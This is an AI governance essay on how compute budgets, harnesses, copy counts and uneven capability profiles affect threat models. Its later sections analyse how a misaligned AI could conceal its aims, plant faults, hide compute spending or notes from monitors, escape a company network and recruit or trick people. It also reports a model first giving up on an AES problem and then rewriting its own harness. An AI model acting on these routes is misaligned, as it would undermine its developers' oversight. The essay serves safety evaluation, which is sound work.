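Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero could use the same trained network to play far better than any human or about as well as a top professional, depending on how much computing it did for each move. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before choosing one and 3,055 when it played without searching. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s.

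### A sentence with blanks

The missing conditions fit into one sentence:

> In harness ___, the AI completes task ___ with probability ___. Each attempt costs ___ and takes at most ___, and ___ copies can run at once.

The cost of succeeding depends on the success rate and on how certain someone wants to be of success. If an attempt costs $100,000 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, a success costs $1 million on average. Someone who wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success has to budget for 29 attempts, or $2.9 million. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and that someone can tell which one worked.

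A reader of Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* agreed that definitions need to state resources, but doubted that the amount makes much difference. The reader argued that an AI can do only a little more at an absurd cost than at a reasonable one, and that the next model usually improves on both. This was probably a fair description in early 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) guessed that an AI with a 40 percent success rate at human cost and speed would reach only 45 to 50 percent if it could take ten times as long. More recent results suggest that large budgets can make more difference than this.

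### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. An international team that included Leiden researchers designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

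Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one of the company's researchers. The attack cuts HAWK's effective key size roughly in half. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

| Blank | The HAWK attack |
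|---|---|
| Task | Find and verify an attack much better than any that experts knew |
| Harness | Several agents exchanging messages in a sealed environment, with mathematical software and published papers |
| Human help | One researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, mostly managing the project |
| Probability of success | Unknown, since this is one success on one target |
| Cost | About $100,000 |
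| Time | About 60 hours |
| Copies at once | At most about 2,700 such projects |

The last figure is a rough calculation. The project cost about $1,700 an hour. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, which is about $4.6 million an hour. If Anthropic spent all of it on projects like this one, it could run about 2,700 at once. (The $100,000 is what a customer would have paid, so Anthropic's own costs may be lower and the number higher.)

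The harness also mattered. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but a second worked out how to use it, so an agent working alone might have given up.

Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. At first it wouldn't work on the problem because it considered progress impossible. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas. It found the improved attack after producing about a billion tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Evaluators who stopped after the first runs would have reported that the model lacked the ability. Harnesses also affect scores on standard tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

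Checking an AI's work can take longer than producing it. Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the key. The essay argues that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A budget for many attempts therefore helps an AI most on tasks like breaking a code, where success is obvious.

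### The superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario defines a "superhuman coder" by computing budget, number of copies and speed. An AI company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5 percent of its computing power. On average, the agents must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together they would supply 30 × 30 = 900 times the coding labor the company would have if all its research engineers were as good as its best one. The definition doesn't require research taste, so research would speed up by much less.

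Suppose a company has 200 research engineers, and each agent needs four chips. For its model to count as a superhuman coder, the company must run 6,000 agents, 30 for each engineer, on 24,000 chips. Those chips can be at most 5 percent of its computing power, so it must own 480,000. If it owns only 300,000, the model doesn't qualify, but it could if the company bought enough chips. If the company then hires 100 more engineers, it needs 9,000 agents and 720,000 chips, and the model may no longer qualify. The AI Futures Project's later milestone, the Automated Coder, is much less demanding.

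The two factors of 30 affect a threat model differently. The company would get the same labor from 180,000 agents working at the best engineer's speed as from 6,000 working 30 times as fast, but the fast agents would leave reviewers much less time to stop a suspicious project.

Lifland and Jurkovic treat speed and cost as a separate gap that developers have to close after an AI can do the work at human speed and cost. Lifland's median estimate for closing it was about 7 months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80 percent interval of 1 to 48 months. Professional forecasters gave a median of 13.5 months. While developers were still closing the gap, the AI could already plant a fault as skillfully as a superhuman coder.

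### TED-AI and the price of an expert

Greenblatt's TED-AI must finish tasks at least twice as fast as top human experts and cost no more than five times as much. His definition originally said "2x cheaper", but he changed it because an AI that outperformed the experts would also change the prices being compared. Employers would need fewer experts, so wages would fall, and they would want more AI, so the price of computing would rise. This would continue until many employers had little preference between hiring an expert and using the AI.

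For example, suppose an expert earns $200 an hour and an AI does the same work for $100 of computing, exactly half as much. A few years later, the AI's success has lowered experts' pay to $120 and raised the price of the computing to $200. The AI now costs about 1.7 times as much as the expert, so it fails the original clause even though it has lost no ability. It still passes the new clause, which allows it to cost up to $600.

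The new clause allows for larger price changes but doesn't remove the problem. If experts' pay fell to $60 and the computing cost $330, the AI would fail again. Prices could also change before any AI reaches this level. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also allows a factor of five on cost, so it has the same weakness.

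Another solution, suggested by Greenblatt, is to use the wages and computing prices one would expect from earlier trends if AI had not automated any labor. This would keep the level fixed, but two judges would have to agree on hypothetical prices. A developer could instead state the amount of computing in chip-hours, which don't depend on wages or market prices, though few people outside the industry would know whether 10,000 chip-hours is a lot.

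### How a level moves without a more capable model

The cost of running an AI of a given ability falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware cuts the cost of computing by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and that more efficient software cuts the amount of computing needed by a factor of about 3 a year. Together, these make a fixed task at least 4 times cheaper each year.

Prices have fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a factor of 13 a year since 2023. These figures also reflect competition between companies. The table applies each rate to a task that costs $1 million today.

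| Yearly decline | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (computing cost) | $250,000 | $62,500 | $15,600 |
| 5x (price) | $200,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 10x (price) | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 13x (price) | $77,000 | $5,900 | $460 |

At the slowest rate, the same spending on hardware would run 16 times as many copies after two years. Chips a company already owns would run only about 9 times as many, because the rest of the improvement comes from newer chips. A price cut that only reduces the company's profit doesn't add copies.

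If a company's threshold is an AI doing the task for less than $100,000, the AI will cross it in about 20 months if costs fall at the slowest rate and 11 months at the fastest, even if nobody builds anything more capable. A safety assessment that includes a cost therefore needs an expiry date.

Old abilities may also become less dangerous as they become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues point out that in contests such as cyber defense, both sides would use more AI and may need the best models available. A break-in that costs $1 million today might cost $62,500 in two years, but by then defenders could have used the same tools to fix the flaw it exploits.

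### When spending rises faster than prices fall

New abilities can be expensive even as old ones get cheaper. If the price of a token falls to a quarter of what it was a year earlier, but the best agents use ten times as many tokens per task, each task costs 2.5 times as much.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for this effect in METR's 2025 data by dividing the cost of running an AI on a task by the hours a human expert would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is about what a human software engineer costs. A task less than three times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much ($240 instead of $10). At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour.

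Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that real-world use will fall further behind METR's time horizons. He warns that the data may overstate the costs of OpenAI's models several times over. Others who have analyzed METR's data find that the cost of AI relative to human labor has not risen from one leading model to the next. The direction of the trend is therefore uncertain, but a particular model's cost can clearly rise steeply near its limit.

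In his report on inference scaling, Ord considers what would happen if most progress came from using more computing on each task. If an AI needed 100 times as much, its developer could run only 1 percent as many copies on the same chips. The first human-level AI might cost more than the people it could replace.

A developer can train a new model on the expensive version's answers so that it gives similar answers with much less computing, and then repeat the process, which is how AlphaGo Zero learned. Ord thinks it is unclear whether this would work as well for language models. If it did, the number of copies could jump much sooner than expected from the hardware trend.

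### How many copies could one company run?

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates the number for autumn 2025, when OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output equaled the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that the AI can do.

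OpenAI has bought many more chips since then. The 2025 estimate was based on the equivalent of 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later put the company's stock at about 1.7 million. If nothing else had changed, the estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 11 million.

Another way to estimate the number is from the world's supply of chips. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run continuously. They based this on projected shipments of memory, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The table uses their result to estimate the number for one large company at the end of 2026.

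| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using today's best models, on all chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 33 million | 171 million |
| Agents those chips could run by the end of 2026, if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year | 7 million | 37 million |
| One company with a tenth of the chips | 700,000 | 3.7 million |
| The same company, using 44 percent of its chips to run models | 300,000 | 1.6 million |
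| Full-time employees who would work the same weekly hours | 1.3 million | 7 million |

The growth rate comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A tenth is a reasonable share for a leading company, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The 44 percent is Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI that year.

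A leading company could therefore probably run between a few hundred thousand and a few million agents at once, far below Karnofsky's 300 million. The range is wide mainly because some agents use far more computing than others. Li and Bye find that the chips made through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least 11 times as many as with the best models. Anthropic's 2,700 possible HAWK projects are at the other extreme. A company that reports a number of copies should also specify what each copy is doing.

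The significance of the number of copies also depends on their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies on 6 percent of its computing power. Each would think at 50 times human speed, making them equivalent to 50 million people.

### One expensive success or millions of cheap ones

A high price offers little protection against threats that require only one success, such as an AI breaking out of a secure network. Ord makes a similar point about criminal groups that want help with a chemical or biological weapon. They need high performance on only a few tasks, so they could use far more computing on each one than an ordinary user would. He adds that this could undermine laws that apply only to models trained with a large amount of computing. A model trained with a hundredth of the legal threshold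 might perform like one well above it if someone spent 10,000 times as much on running it.

Other threats are practical only if an AI can be used many times at low cost. For example, at $10 a conversation, it would cost $1 billion for an AI to hold a persuasive conversation with each of 100 million voters. If the cost fell fourfold each year, it would be about $63 million after two years, so the threat could become practical without the AI becoming any more persuasive.

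The four-step example includes both kinds of threat.

| Step | What the AI mostly needs | Blanks that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal | Cheap, fast success every time someone might be checking | Probability of success, time |
| Sabotage | Possibly one well-placed fault | Probability of success at a high budget |
| Spread | One difficult breakout, then computers to run on | Probability of success at a high budget, then running cost |
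| Prevail | Many copies working quickly for a long time | Cost, speed, number of copies |

A misaligned AI inside its developer may find it easy to hide what it spends. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, $100,000 pays for less than 80 seconds of the company's computing. A company would be more likely to notice an unauthorized project if it checked what its agents use computing power for.

An escaped AI would have more trouble because it would no longer have its developer's chips. Running one team of agents like the one that attacked HAWK would cost about $15 million a year at current prices. The AI would have to earn or steal that money, find free computers, or manage with less computing and therefore less ability. The danger from copies that have already escaped could grow each year as running them becomes cheaper.

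High initial costs have one benefit for safety. Ord suggests that if the first AI able to carry out a dangerous task can do it only at great expense, researchers could study and demonstrate it before it has large effects on society. Evaluators can look for such abilities by spending more than any ordinary user would. If costs fall fourfold a year, a test with 16 times the usual budget shows what the usual budget will buy in about two years.

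## Uneven capability profiles and single scores

Even with a fixed budget and harness, an AI that excels at one task may fail at another that people find easier. Researchers call a mix of abilities, some far above human level and others far below it, an uneven or "jagged" profile. A single score combines these abilities, and how it does so can determine which threat models seem to apply.

### The jagged frontier

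The word "jagged" goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the term to Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers. As an example of jaggedness, she says that leading models from 2024 correctly answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but struggled to tell whether lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

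Newer models no longer make many of these mistakes, but their profiles are still uneven. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including kinds of memory, planning and social skill. Scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that different companies' models have roughly similar strengths and weaknesses.

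Prunty and colleagues compare their method to measuring a high jumper. If an athlete has cleared 85 percent of her jumps, you can't predict whether she will clear two meters unless you know how high the bar was each time. Similarly, you can't predict whether an AI will succeed at a task from its average benchmark score unless you know how demanding the questions were. They therefore had a language model grade each question from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability it demands, and then estimated the level at which each system starts to fail. This is close to what a threat model needs, because it lets you directly compare the capabilities a task demands with those the AI has.

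Toner expects the unevenness to last for some time, partly because training works best where results are easy to check. Some jobs also depend on knowledge nobody has written down, such as which colleague can approve an exception. Physical work is harder for AI than work on a computer. AI also does worse when people are trying to trick it, which matters for the last step of the four-step example. An AI that does excellent research with cooperative colleagues might do badly against a security team that feeds it false information.

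### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on human ability tests. The paper divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and an AI that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

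| Domain | What the tests include | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, inferring what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
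| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The zeros have different causes. GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because it could not process images or sound. GPT-5 could process both, but neither model had any appreciable ability to store new memories. Both models also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, but their overall retrieval scores hide this because they earned 4 of the 10 retrieval points by producing ideas quickly. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so these profiles are now more useful as examples than as descriptions of current systems.

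The equal weights suit a measure of breadth, which Hendrycks and colleagues intended, but they don't reflect what a misaligned AI would need. Planning is worth one point, the same as musical judgment. Inferring what other people know, which an AI would need to deceive them, is worth two points, while the quality of the AI's speaking voice is worth three. No domain covers hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that several dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI, such as AI that can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or sustain itself without human help. A threat model based on one of these would need its own test.

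Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead, because an AI could score 90 percent and still have a form of amnesia if its only zero was for memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, does not use a total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

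Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The AI's score for a faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. An AI below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, because several faculties don't yet have good tests. Two of these, metacognition and social cognition, are especially relevant to concealment.

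This baseline works well for judging whether an AI is as general as people are, but it can overstate an AI's ability in rare skills. If only one adult in 100 can pick a lock, an AI reaches the 99th percentile by being as good as the worst lockpicker. A threat model that involves planting faults in code needs a comparison with the engineers who review that code. Google DeepMind's earlier grid defines its levels in a way that is closer to this.

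Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring the unevenness itself. For each task i, they calculate how many standard deviations the AI's score xᵢ is above or below the human average μᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Morris and colleagues cap each result at limits such as −3 and 3 so that extreme scores don't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped results. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was above the human baseline on both tasks, by 2.29 and 0.47, so its index was 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to show that AI is becoming more even, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the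 method.

The index measures the spread of abilities and ignores their level. An AI whose ability is the same on every task scores zero, whether that ability is terrible or superb. The cap also removes information that matters for threat models, because an AI 10 standard deviations above people at hacking gets the same value for that task as one that is 3 above.

### Two systems and a notebook

Suppose testers score two AIs from 0 to 100 on ten skills. System A gets 90 on nine of them and 10 on memory, for a mean of 82. System B gets 70 on all ten. A threat model involves a plan that takes several weeks. To carry it out, an AI needs to score at least 60 on memory but doesn't need to score above 70 on any other skill. Only B could carry out the plan, although A has the higher mean.

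Now suppose the company lets A keep notes in a file, and the notes work as well as a memory score of 65 would. A then meets every requirement, and it is much better than B at the other nine skills. The model itself is the same, but it now has an affordance that makes up for its one weakness.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is using very long inputs to make up for a lack of long-term memory. They consider this expensive and inadequate for work that builds up over days or weeks, and they argue that people who mistake workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. A threat model only requires that the plan works, so workarounds count there even if they are right about AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is more useful here because it recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, although the result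 then depends partly on the harness. If a model fails a threat's requirements because of one weak skill, evaluators should check whether a cheap tool could replace that skill.

Staff can read the notebook, so if A is misaligned and has to write down a secret plan to remember it, monitors could find it. The notes could meet the memory requirement but make concealment harder, unless A can disguise them. The company could also take the notebook away.

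Several methods combine the ten scores into a single score. One is the harmonic mean, which is 10 divided by the sum of 1/score over the ten skills, so one very low score lowers it sharply.

| Statistic | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 90 | 70 | A |
| Mean | 82 | 70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 70 | A |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 70 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 | B |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this idea to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. It averages a range of means, from the ordinary mean to the harmonic mean, by measuring the area under the curve. GPT-5's ordinary mean of 58 percent (one point above the original total) falls to 24 percent on this measure. A and B would both score about 70, so the measure lowers A's score for its poor memory but doesn't distinguish between two systems that pose very different risks.

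Another drawback of the geometric mean is that it multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4, with four zeros, and GPT-5, with one, both end up near zero, so the result doesn't reflect GPT-5's large improvement in reasoning, vision and hearing.

### Minimum, mean or maximum

The minimum is the right statistic when a plan requires several abilities and nothing can replace any of them. But evaluators should include only the abilities the plan requires. Otherwise an irrelevant weakness, such as a poor sense of rhythm, could lower the minimum. They should also compare each ability with the level the plan requires. In the notation from the first section, where cᵢ is the AI's level of ability i and rᵢ is the level the plan requires, the AI can carry out the plan only if the smallest value of cᵢ − rᵢ is at least zero.

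Scoring an AI by its weakest skill can make a safety team act much too late. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) points out that by the time a very uneven AI reaches human level at its worst skill, it will be far beyond human level at most others. Judging a system by its worst performance is cautious when the concern is accidents, but when the concern is what an AI could do on purpose, its worst performance is a lagging indicator. Morris and colleagues risk the same mistake by describing an AI's level of AGI as the "floor" of its general capability, although they also recommend tracking the peaks above it.

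The maximum matters when an AI has several ways to succeed and needs only one. Suppose an AI could break out of a company in two ways. Hacking takes a hacking score of 80 and a planning score of 60. Talking an employee into helping over several weeks takes 75 in persuasion and 60 in memory. System A can break out by hacking, with at least 10 points to spare on each skill. System B can do neither, because it falls 10 points short on hacking and 5 points short on persuasion. This time A is the dangerous one, even without a notebook. The calculation uses both the minimum and the maximum, taking the smallest margin for each way of breaking out and then the largest of these results.

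The mean is useful when harm adds up over many separate tasks. If the scores are success rates, each task relies on one skill, and a company assigns equal numbers of tasks for each of the ten skills, A will complete 82 percent of its tasks and B 70 percent. If each AI planted a fault in one of every 100 tasks it completed, A would plant about 8 faults per 1,000 assigned tasks and B about 7. But the mean has to be weighted to match the work the AI does. If 80 percent of the tasks relied on memory, A would complete only 26 percent of all its tasks.

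Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between short spans of 2 meters and long, dangerous spans of 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 meters. Prunty and colleagues address the same problem in workplaces by asking 410 employees how much each capability matters for their work. Their weighted scores help a company choose tasks for AI, but they note that the scores don't show whether the AI reaches the minimum level a task requires.

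Many real plans fall between these cases, because a weak skill makes success less likely without ruling it out. Coey suggests estimating the chance of completing a sequence of tasks by multiplying the chances of success at each one. If a plan uses each of the ten skills once and each score is the percentage chance of success, A succeeds 3.9 percent of the time and B 2.8 percent. Raising memory to 90 would increase A's chance to 35 percent but B's to only 3.6 percent. Improving the weakest skill of a very uneven AI can make it far more dangerous, so a safety team should watch that skill closely.

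People can also fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. In Coey's model of the economy, a company gives each task to a person or an AI, whichever is better at it. An AI with a hidden aim could try something similar by hiring people to do what it does badly, or tricking them into doing it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly uneven AI may pose less risk of loss of control because it depends on people to fill its gaps. This is plausible when those people know what they are contributing to, but someone who sees only one harmless-looking task provides little protection.

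### Do abilities rise together?

The best argument for single scores is that AIs good at one thing are usually good at others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explained the pattern. In human studies, the first factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores.

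The figure for AI can be much higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had results on all five main benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in those results. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66 percent. If the same were true of every skill, testers could measure a few skills and predict the others.

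But much of this correlation may come from progress over time. Older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies than younger ones, so the two correlate strongly across a school's pupils, though neither causes the other. Similarly, almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample includes both weak models from 2023 and strong ones from 2025. Krakauer adds that companies train models on overlapping data and try to do well on the same well-known tests.

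He tried to reduce the effect of time by analyzing each period separately, using four benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.43. These declines would fit a shift toward specialized training, but the later period includes only four models, and with so few, unrelated scores can appear to share a large factor by chance. Neither the 64 percent nor the decline is therefore firm evidence.

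A strong general factor also wouldn't rule out System A. Even if one factor explained 90 percent of the variation, the remaining 10 percent could include one disastrous weakness or one dangerous strength. The benchmarks in these studies measured knowledge and problem solving, so they can't show whether hacking, deception and evading monitors rise together.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, puts the idea of a general factor to practical use. It combines many benchmarks into one score with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. A simple version predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

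1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the questions right. Fitting the formula to many results at once places models and benchmarks on one scale. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this makes it possible to score a model that has taken only some of the tests, and to replace benchmarks that have become too easy.

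These advantages help when measuring the pace of progress over several years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming around April 2024. Anthropic used its own version of the index to assess Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* concluded from the results that the company seemed to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Such an index could provide an early warning for a threat model in which AI progress suddenly accelerates.

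The index is much less suitable for deciding whether an AI could carry out a particular plan. Each model has only one value of C, so if the index places A above B, the formula predicts that A will do better on every benchmark, including memory. The formula treats any result that doesn't fit as an error, but A's weak memory is what prevents the plan from working. A company that uses the index should therefore also publish the benchmarks on which a model did much better or worse than the formula predicted.

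### Pacing AI by perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading companies agree on limits to AI development, with perplexity as a single shared metric (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for companies to agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

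Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Testers record the probability p that the model gave to each actual next piece of text, then average −ln p to get the log-perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and more recent models below 0.8. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8, and argued that perplexity has remained a reliable measure of raw capability while benchmarks have become outdated within months. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right piece of text rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 45 percent at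 0.8. This difference seems small for such a large change in ability, so companies would have to measure it precisely, on the same private text.

A limit on perplexity could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model.

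Perplexity is also an average, and a dangerous skill may make up very little of the test text. Suppose 0.1 percent of the text is about breaking into computers, and a new model's log-perplexity on that part falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Its overall log-perplexity would fall by only 0.0005, which is 1/160 of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A limit on perplexity might slow general AI progress and give safety researchers more time, but companies would still need separate tests for the abilities that each threat model requires.

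### Is AI uneven, or is the ruler?

People judge how uneven an AI's capabilities are by comparing them with their own. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", and by their definition an AI with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would be perfectly smooth. Human abilities are uneven too. Almost nobody can multiply two 20-digit numbers without paper, which is trivial for a computer, but people don't call human intelligence jagged for that reason.

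Like Aguilera Briones, Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. He also proves, within a formal model, that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general.

How jagged a profile looks depends on the scale. If testers rescaled all ten skills so that System A scored 50 on each, A would look even and B would look like a specialist with one large peak, in memory. But under any such rescaling, B would still have the better memory and A would still be better at everything else. The testers would also have to rescale the skill levels a plan requires, so an AI that can't remember a plan long enough to carry it out would fall short on any scale.

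Comparing AI with humans is still useful for finding weak points in safeguards, since people designed most safeguards with other people in mind. Coey's example is an AI that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging whether the person asking intends harm. An employer would expect a scientist with that knowledge to recognize at least an obviously suspicious request. Similarly, a company that gives an AI more responsibility because it writes excellent code may assume, without testing, that it also has a senior engineer's judgment.

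## Thresholds for named dangerous skills

AI abilities are uneven, so listing the skills a threat requires and setting a threshold for each can be more useful than looking for one overall level. Bostrom drew up such a list in *Superintelligence*, and AI companies now set thresholds for named skills in their safety policies.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6, Bostrom describes six tasks that would be strategically important to an AI trying to gain power. He calls extreme ability at any of them a "cognitive superpower".

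| Superpower | Skills involved | How it could help the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and other ways to increase intelligence | Making itself smarter |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals despite intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting supporters, talking its way out of confinement |
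| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stealing money and computing power, escaping |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology | Building weapons or surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people will pay for | Buying influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so being better than every individual hacker isn't enough. A safety team that waited for an AI to reach that threshold would probably act too late, but it could use the same list of skills with lower thresholds.

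Bostrom also argues that an AI with one superpower may be able to acquire the rest. The clearest case is intelligence amplification, because an AI that can make itself smarter can keep doing so until it is good at the other five tasks. An AI that excelled only at strategizing might get there less directly, for example by arranging to become the system that human researchers choose to improve. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a very large group of human-like minds might be very productive but poor at strategy, and an engineering AI might excel only at designing technology.

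If he is right, a low score on one skill is only temporary reassurance when the AI is exceptional at another.

Concealment is not one of the six, although in a later chapter Bostrom discusses an AI that hides its aim. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all mention concealment in their current policies.

### Instrumental reasoning

Instrumental reasoning means working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. An AI with a hidden aim could use this skill to conclude that it should behave well during tests. Google DeepMind (2025) chose instrumental reasoning as an early sign of "deceptive alignment", its term for the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

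Google now calls the threshold "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it when instrumental reasoning makes it good enough at discovering and using relevant details of the setting it runs in, and at getting around basic oversight, that it might undermine human control. Evaluators can test these abilities by putting a model in a simulated workplace and seeing what it learns about its situation, or whether it can do something without a monitor noticing. Google also considers expert opinion, outside evaluations and what it learns after release.

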